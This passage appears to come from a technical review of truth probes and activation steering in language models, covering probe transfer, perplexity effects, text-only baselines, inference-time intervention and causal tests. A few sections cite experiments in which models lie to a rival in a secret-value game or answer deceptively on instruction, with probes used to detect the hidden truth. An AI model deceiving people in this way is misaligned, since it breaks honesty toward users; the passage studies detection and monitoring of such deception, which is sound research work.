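Poulis and colleagues then varied the number of cities. In-format AUROC fell when the list grew from two cities to three, and hardly fell further with four or five. They suspect that a list of two allows a shortcut, because the model can check each city directly without keeping count. Statement length is probably not the main cause, because going from three cities to five also makes the statements longer but barely lowers AUROC. The difficulty with longer lists appeared in all four models they tested.

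You can apply this check to a benchmark by grouping its questions by number of steps and computing AUROC for each group. A probe that works on one-step questions and fails on the rest may still be useful for simple factual answers.

This comparison can show where a probe stops working, but not whether the model could do the task. Poulis and colleagues didn't compare their probes with the model's own answers, so the model's counting mistakes may partly explain the weaker signal. Difficulty is a plausible explanation for Bao and colleagues' modest results on multi-step exam questions, but less so for trivia, where most questions ask for a single fact.

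### Is the wording unusual?

Haller and colleagues altered their texts in ways that ranged from typos and translation to the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, and they measured how unfamiliar the wording was by its perplexity. They retrained the probe for each alteration, so their results show whether the truth signal itself weakens when the wording is unfamiliar.

AUROC fell as perplexity rose for every model family and probing method tested. With a small neural network probe on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the slope was −1.76 on MMLU and between −0.43 and −0.77 on three other datasets. A second analysis of MMLU in the same paper gives a slope of −0.53, so the ranking of the datasets by slope is less certain than the decline itself.

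The decline was about as steep on questions the model answered correctly as on the full set. A model can thus answer a question correctly while its activations separate right from wrong answers poorly once the wording changes. Larger models were not more robust, since the 70B version of Llama had the steepest decline of all the models compared.

The simplest way to test whether unusual wording made a probe fail on a benchmark is to rewrite a sample of the questions in plain, common wording, check that their meaning is unchanged, and apply the same probe again. If AUROC recovers, unusual wording was at least part of the problem. Comparing the benchmark's perplexity with that of the training statements is quicker but less reliable. Haller and colleagues found that translation lowered AUROC considerably without measurably raising perplexity, so normal perplexity doesn't rule out a problem with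 wording.

Their experiments show that the activations lose signal, but they don't measure how much more signal a statement-trained probe would miss because its direction no longer fits the new format. Some of the alterations, such as Yoda-style wording, are also rare in real use, although many users make typos or ask questions in other languages.

### Would a classifier that sees only the words do as well?

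A probe's score may reflect patterns in the wording that are unrelated to what the model knows. To measure this, *How High Is 0.6?* trains the words-only classifier mentioned earlier on the probe's training data, then tests it without retraining on the probe's test data to get a score called the transfer floor.

One example uses a transfer that *How High Is 0.6?* took from *The Geometry of Truth*, from number comparisons to Spanish translations. The words-only classifier reached 49% accuracy, about the same as guessing, while the published probes reached 97%. The paper also expresses the probe's advantage as a share of the largest possible improvement over the floor:

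(0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.94.

The result is very different without transfer. The classifier was 99% accurate when it was trained on statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and tested on others of the same kind. A probe with the same accuracy on that test would provide almost no evidence that it detects anything beyond the words.

Floors can also help explain reversed rankings. After training on "larger than", the words-only classifier got every "smaller than" statement wrong, because the number words that had appeared in true statements now appeared in false ones. The published probe for LLaMA-2-13B was 7% accurate on this transfer, so it behaved much like the words-only classifier. The probe for the 70B model reached 55%. The formula for the probe's advantage doesn't apply when the floor is well below chance, so the paper compares the accuracies directly.

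When a probe scores poorly on question-answer data, it is useful to compare it with a classifier trained on the same statements. If the classifier gets 0.60 and the probe gets 0.62, the probe has added almost nothing. A probe trained on question-answer pairs needs a separate baseline, a classifier also trained on those pairs, and that baseline can be very high. On HaluEval QA, a set of correct and invented answers, the six-feature classifier of Namjoo and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.973, mainly because the invented answers averaged 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. On BoolQ, its AUROC was only 0.525.

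Another baseline for accuracy is the score from always choosing the more common label. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares this score with the accuracy of a classifier given only the question's text, then subtracts the higher of the two from the probe's accuracy. If 70% of a model's answers are correct, a probe with 72% accuracy improves on the higher baseline by at most two percentage points. The question-only classifier also shows how much of the probe's score could come from recognising hard questions.

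A low floor doesn't prove that the data are free of such clues. Features of the answer alone can miss a pattern that appears only when the question and answer are read together, and a better text classifier might raise the floor. If the probe beats the floor, the activations add information beyond those simple features, but that information could be about common belief or plausibility instead of truth.

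### Would asking the model do as well?

The last comparison is with the model's own judgement. The usual method is to show the model a question with an answer, ask whether the answer is true, and use the probability it gives to the word "True" as the score. This score needs no probe training, and it can be compared with the probe's score on the same answers using AUROC or K.

Gekhman and colleagues made this comparison for about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and added the correct answer if it was missing. Using an in-format probe gave a higher average K than asking the model in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The relative increase in K averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

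One question is which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. When asked, Gemma gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same probability of being correct, 0.98. The probe ranked every right answer above every wrong one. But it was trained on answers to similar questions, so the experiment doesn't show that a statement-trained probe would also do better than asking the model.

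If the model judges answers well when asked but the probe doesn't, the likely cause is the probe's direction, or the token or layer it reads, rather than a lack of knowledge in the model. If both do poorly, the model may not know the answers, but the results for Gemma show that activations can contain information that the model's judgements don't reveal. Equal scores are harder to interpret, because the probe may be detecting the model's own assessment of the answers.

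Asking the model also becomes less accurate on unfamiliar text. On simple statements in Llama 3.1 8B, Haller and colleagues found that the AUROC for asking the model fell faster with rising perplexity (slope −0.64) than the AUROC for either kind of probe (−0.43 and −0.46). The comparison should therefore use the benchmark's actual wording, since the ranking of methods may change between clean and messy questions.

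## Changing a model's answers with truth directions

Researchers also use truth directions to change what a model says. In a method called steering, they add a vector that points towards "true" to the model's activations while it writes an answer. If a direction learned from one kind of text improves answers on another kind, the two may share a representation of truth. This inference is risky because a direction can raise a model's score without separating right answers from wrong ones. Most steering experiments also use directions learned from questions instead of statements.

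### Inference-time intervention

The best-known method is inference-time intervention (ITI), from *Inference-Time Intervention*. The paper trains its probes on TruthfulQA's questions and answers, so its transfer tests are between sets of questions and don't involve statements. ITI changes the outputs of attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. LLaMA-7B, the main model in the experiments, has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers.

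The method has five steps:

1. Join each TruthfulQA question to each of its reference answers, which gives 5,918 pairs, and record every head's output at the last token.
2. Train a logistic regression probe for each head on four fifths of the pairs and measure its accuracy on the rest. Many heads do no better than guessing, while the best reaches 83.3%.
3. Select the K heads with the most accurate probes. The researchers settled on 48.
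4. For each selected head, take the direction θ from its average output on false answers to its average output on true ones, scaled to length 1. Then compute σ, the standard deviation of the head's outputs along θ.
5. While the model writes its answer, add ασθ to the head's output at every token, where α sets the strength.

For a token's activation x at layer l, this gives

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + Σₕ Qₕ (Attₕ(Pₕxₗ) + ασₕθₕ).

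Pₕ maps the activation into the smaller space of head h, Attₕ combines it with information from other tokens, and Qₕ maps the result back. Only the last term is new, and it is zero for heads outside the selected set. The formula leaves out the rest of the layer.

Suppose a head's output had only two numbers, (1.0, 0.5), with θ = (0.6, 0.8) and σ = 0.2. At a strength of 15, the added vector is 15 × 0.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4), and the new output is (2.8, 2.9). Its position along θ moves from 1.0 to 4.0, a shift of 15 standard deviations. The researchers chose this strength for LLaMA-7B, so ITI pushes the outputs of a few heads far outside their usual range.

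The added vector is the same for every question, so it can't contain the answer to any of them. It can only change how the model uses what it has already computed.

### Gains on TruthfulQA

GPT-judge scored whether each written answer was true, and a similar model scored whether it was informative. The main score is the percentage of true answers multiplied by the percentage of informative ones, so a model can't do well by always replying "I have no comment". The last column gives accuracy on the multiple-choice version.

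| Model | True answers | True × informative | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6% → 49.1% | 30.5% → 43.5% | 25.7% → 25.9% |
| Alpaca | 32.7% → 66.6% | 32.5% → 65.1% | 27.8% → 31.9% |
| Vicuna | 55.6% → 88.6% | 51.5% → 74.0% | 33.3% → 38.9% |

Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions. The directions for LLaMA-7B itself came from only 5% of the questions. Putting solved examples in the prompt gave LLaMA-7B a combined score of 49.5%, which was better than ITI alone, and using both methods raised the score to 51.4%.

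Dividing the combined score by the share of true answers gives the share of informative answers. For Vicuna, this share fell from about 93% to 84%. As the intervention gets stronger, the combined score first rises and then falls, because the model replaces informative answers with safe ones.

### Transfer to other questions

The researchers then applied the TruthfulQA heads, directions and strength to three other datasets without adjusting them. For Natural Questions and TriviaQA, GPT-4 wrote a plausible wrong answer to each question, and the model scored a point if it gave the true answer a higher probability than the wrong one.

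| Dataset | LLaMA-7B | With ITI | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 46.6% | 51.3% | 50% |
| TriviaQA | 89.6% | 91.1% | 50% |
| MMLU | 35.7% | 40.2% | 25% |

All three scores rose, so the directions have some use outside TruthfulQA. But the gains are between 1.5 and 4.7 percentage points, and on Natural Questions ITI only brought the model from slightly below guessing to slightly above it. The tests also don't measure what the model would write, and multiple-choice accuracy is a poor guide to that. On TruthfulQA, LLaMA-7B's written answers improved a lot while its multiple-choice accuracy hardly changed.

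*Steering When Necessary* repeated the first two tests with Llama-2-7B-Chat and a method that steers only when the answer so far seems untruthful. After each new token, probes on 24 heads estimate how likely it is that the answer is untruthful. If their average estimate p exceeds a threshold, the method deletes the last ten tokens and has the model rewrite them with steering of strength p · α, so the steering is stronger when p is higher.

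The transfer results use the true answer's share of the total probability instead of accuracy. On Natural Questions, that share rose from 49.5% to 56.5% with ITI and 59.3% with backtracking. On TriviaQA, it rose from 61.2% to 66.5% with ITI and 67.6% with backtracking. These gains are larger than in the original experiment, but they still come from comparing supplied answers, and plain ITI produced most of each gain.

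On TruthfulQA, steering raised the combined score for written answers only when it included going back to rewrite the answer. The score was 80.6% with rewriting and 62.1% without it, compared with 66.5% for the unsteered model. By the time a probe detects an error, the model is often already committed to the wrong answer.

### Free-form tests on newer models

ITI's results depend heavily on the choice of heads, which may explain why they don't always replicate on newer models. Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REAL*, argue that linear probes often pick the wrong heads. For each head, they train a small network to compress the head's output into a short code, then score the head by how well the codes separate true answers from false ones. Their main version steers 48 heads along the same kind of direction as ITI, pushing higher-scoring heads harder.

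They had GPT-5 mini judge written answers to TruthfulQA questions:

| Method | Llama-2-7B-Chat: true | Llama-2-7B-Chat: informative | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: true | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 33.3% | 5.3% | 76.1% | 22.7% |
| ITI | 54.6% | 6.2% | 57.5% | 25.8% |
| REAL | 77.6% | 27.6% | 80.6% | 39.8% |

On balance, ITI made almost a fifth of the Qwen model's previously truthful answers untruthful. It also lowered multiple-choice accuracy from 40.2% to 24.5%, close to chance. Zhan and colleagues suspect that the cause is grouped-query attention, a design in which several heads share part of their computation. The set-up may matter too. For the base model Qwen2.5-7B, they report that ITI lowered accuracy by about 9 points, while the figures in *Steering When Necessary* imply a gain of about 1 point.

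Scores from different judges are not comparable, so only the differences between methods within one study mean much. Without steering, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave informative answers 99.5% of the time according to the judge in *Steering When Necessary*, compared with 5.3% here. The judge here, GPT-5 mini, had instructions to count a short reply such as "No, that's false" as uninformative.

Zhan and colleagues also tested transfer with answers that had to match a reference exactly. They used the heads selected on TruthfulQA for MQuAKE, whose questions require combining several facts, and CLUTRR, which tests reasoning about relationships described in a text. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, accuracy on MQuAKE rose from 21.0% to 30.4% with ITI and 36.4% with REAL. On CLUTRR, it rose from 38.0% to 47.0% with ITI and 51.3% with REAL. These results are better evidence of transfer than the multiple-choice tests, but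 exact matching depends on an answer's form as well as its content, so some of the gain could come from plainer replies.

Steering doesn't have to make answers much less informative. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) uses control theory to choose the intervention. On written TruthfulQA answers, it raised the combined score of Llama-3-8B by about 17%, and more than 96% of answers remained informative.

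A single direction may also be too crude for such varied questions. *TruthFlow* (2025) compared the activations for a right and a wrong answer to each question in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The direction from wrong to right varied so much between questions that the paper proposes computing a separate vector for each one. In *Representation Engineering* (2023), adding one fixed honesty vector to the 7B chat model raised its multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA from 31.0% to 34.1%, while contrast vectors, which depend on the input, raised it to 47.9%. But TruthFlow had only a small advantage over ITI in the comparison by Zhan and colleagues, reaching 34.5% against 32.8% in Llama-2-7B-Chat. In the 13B model, it did slightly worse than no steering.

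### Steering with directions learned from statements

Marks and Tegmark came closer to testing statement-trained probes. They learned directions from statements about cities or numbers and used them to change how a model judged Spanish translations. The prompt contained two labelled translations, then a new one, then "This statement is:". They added the direction to the activations at the end of the new statement to make the model judge a false statement as true, or subtracted it to make the model judge a true one as false.

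Let D be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), the difference between the probabilities of the two verdicts. For false statements, the effect of steering is

(D_steered − D_false) / (D_true − D_false).

If D is 0.8 for true statements, −0.6 for false ones, and 0.5 for false ones after steering, the effect is 1.1 / 1.4 = 0.79. An effect of 0 means steering did nothing, and 1 means the model labeled false statements true as confidently as it did true ones.

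| Training text and probe | 13B: false to true | 13B: true to false | 70B: false to true | 70B: true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities, mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations, mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than", mass-mean | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger" and "smaller than", mass-mean | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
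| Likely and unlikely text, mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

These effects are large. The test is also stricter than ITI's main one, which stays within TruthfulQA, because the steered statements were about a different topic from the training data. However, the model was judging a complete statement after two worked examples, and changing a verdict of "TRUE" or "FALSE" is much easier than making a model name the right city.

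Ying and colleagues tested such directions on questions. They used 1,024 factual questions from SimpleQA Verified and paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. They then measured how steering Llama-3.1-8B changed

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer).

The directions came mostly from true and false statements, along with sycophantic answers. Ying and colleagues first found directions that worked across all kinds of text, removed them from the activations, and then looked for directions specific to each kind. Steering along the specific directions raised the difference by 0.05 on average, while steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07.

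Both effects are tiny. If the correct answer is twice as likely as the wrong one, a change of +0.05 makes it 2 × e^0.05 = 2.10 times as likely, and a change of −0.07 makes it 1.86 times as likely. The effects were largest on questions where the model already gave the correct answer a much higher probability than the wrong one, and minimal where it gave the wrong answer the higher probability. Steering therefore changed the model's confidence but rarely turned a wrong answer into a correct one. The specific directions made the wrong answer less likely without changing the probability of the correct one.

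Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction did harm because it mixes factual truth with sycophancy, which is irrelevant to these questions. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm, which is consistent with this explanation. They conclude that a general direction may be good enough for monitoring a model but not for steering it. An ordinary statement-trained probe probably contains some of both kinds of direction, so we can't predict its exact effect from either figure.

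### Why a good probe can steer badly

The best direction for classifying texts as true or false can differ from the best direction for steering a model. A probe's direction should avoid features that vary a lot within each class, while a steering direction should move activations from where false texts lie to where true ones lie.

Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, and true texts average 3 higher than false ones on the first number and 1 higher on the second. Within each class, the first number has a standard deviation of 3 and the second 0.5. The mean difference is (3, 1), but the best linear classifier divides each difference by that number's variance, giving weights of (3/9, 1/0.25) = (0.33, 4). It weights the second number 12 times as heavily as the first because the second is less noisy.

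| Direction | AUROC | Share of a push that goes along the mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.78 | 100% |
| Best classifier | 0.94 | 39% |

Sadeghi and Becker found this pattern in real models. They compared how a series of directions between the two extremes affected TruthfulQA answers, setting the strength of each so that all of them changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. The best probe direction changed the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did. In a wider test covering truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering direction was at least as close to the mean difference as the best probe direction was in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

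ITI shows the same thing. With each direction at its best strength, steering LLaMA-7B along the probes' weights raised its combined score from 30.5% to 34.8%, while steering along the mean difference raised it to 42.3%.

Mass-mean probes may have steered the 13B model more strongly than logistic regression partly because their steps were longer. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it raised the probe's score for the average false statement to its score for the average true one. A probe whose direction is at a large angle to the mean difference needs only a short step for this. In the example above, the best classifier's step would cover only 0.39² ≈ 16% of the distance along the mean difference.

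A probe's perfect AUROC does not guarantee that a small push along its direction will change what a model says. In the secret-value game from *The Truth Was Never Gone*, the probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals had a perfect AUROC, but adding its direction in small doses never made the model tell a rival the truth in 1,000 trials per condition. Larger doses might have worked, and the model's habit of lying was so strong that a slight weakening would not have shown in its answers.

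### More truth or more caution

Since TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as true, steering can also raise the share of true answers by making the model more evasive, even if it corrects no mistakes.

In *Steering When Necessary*, ITI raised the share of Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers that were true from 66.8% to 94.5%, but lowered the share that were informative from 99.5% to 80.6%. The share that were both true and informative isn't reported, but it can't be more than the smaller of the two percentages or less than their sum minus 100%.

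| | True | Informative | Both, at least | Both, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 66.8% | 99.5% | 66.3% | 66.8% |
| ITI | 94.5% | 80.6% | 75.0% | 80.6% |

ITI therefore raised the share of answers that were both true and informative by between 8 and 14 percentage points. The share of true answers rose by almost 28 points, but roughly half or more of that gain came from uninformative answers, so the headline figure greatly overstates how much ITI improved the model.

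Sadeghi and Becker studied caution directly, using factual questions from the PopQA dataset. They computed a direction from questions the model could answer to "unknown" questions, which it didn't answer correctly in any of six attempts, then steered the model towards "unknown". In three models, this increased the share of uncertain errors that became replies such as "I don't know" by 18 to 44 percentage points. The increase was only 2 to 5 percentage points for confident errors, where the model had given the same wrong answer in at least four of five samples.

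They also tested steering on questions that the model had first answered wrongly but had answered correctly in at least one other attempt. Steering corrected 3% to 11% of these, about as many as a random direction did (6% to 9%). It could make the model decline to answer when it was uncertain, but it didn't help the model give a correct answer that it had produced in another attempt. The direction represented "unknown", not truth, so this result doesn't prove that truth directions work the same way. But it shows that a steering method can remove many errors without correcting them, and that confident errors, such as firmly held misconceptions, are the hardest to remove.

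### Does a causal effect show that the model uses the direction?

The main argument for taking steering seriously is that it can provide causal evidence. A probe might rely on a feature that happens to correlate with truth but that the model doesn't use. If changing activations along the probe's direction changes the model's answers, and equally large changes along other directions don't, the model must be sensitive to something along that direction.

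Some experiments include this control. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) learned a direction from 200 TruthfulQA questions and tested it on written answers to the other 617. In Qwen2-7B, the score was 9.1 percentage points higher with the strongest push towards "true" than with the strongest push towards "false". A random direction and one orthogonal to the learned direction each had an effect of less than one point, so the effect is specific to the learned direction. The 9.1-point difference is between the two extremes, however, so the improvement over the unsteered model may be much smaller.

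Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check on a statement-trained probe in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They used the general truth direction from TTPD, the method that separates truth from negation, in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They instructed the model to answer deceptively when asked whether statements were true. In this setting, the direction separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. Removing it from the activations changed the model's verdict on 18% of statements, so the model depends on it to some extent. The other 82% stayed the same, perhaps because the model had the same information elsewhere or because its preference was too strong to reverse.

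They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation down into many features, to find which parts of the direction mattered. Removing the 16 features most closely aligned with the probe changed only 6% to 7% of verdicts. Removing 16 features that ranked highly both for the probe and for the model's own output changed 12%, while removing 16 random features changed less than 1%. The features that most affect a probe's score are therefore often not the ones that most affect the model's verdicts.

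Even the effective features pushed the model towards saying "True" regardless of the statement. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the 16 shared features in a test on 800 statements, 86 verdicts changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

A direction that is a bad probe can also have causal effects. The direction that Marks and Tegmark learned from likely and unlikely text had an effect of up to 0.70 on judgements of Spanish translations, even though as a probe it did worse than chance on some statement sets. They suggest that it worked because true translations are nearly always more likely text than false ones. When the false answer is the more likely text, as with misconceptions, intervening with the same direction could favour the wrong answer.

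A causal effect is therefore good evidence that the model uses a direction on the tested prompts. It is weak evidence that the direction represents truth, and even weaker evidence that a probe's scores will be accurate on a new format. A failure to steer also doesn't show that a probe is detecting the wrong thing, since the most accurate probes often give poor steering directions.

A more informative experiment would use one statement-trained direction to both judge and steer answers to the same questions. The researcher would first measure how well the direction ranks right and wrong answers to each question, then steer the model's written answers along it, using random directions with equally large side effects as controls. To tell whether steering improves the answers or only makes the model more cautious, the researcher would count corrected answers separately from refusals and check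 how many answers that were correct before steering no longer are.
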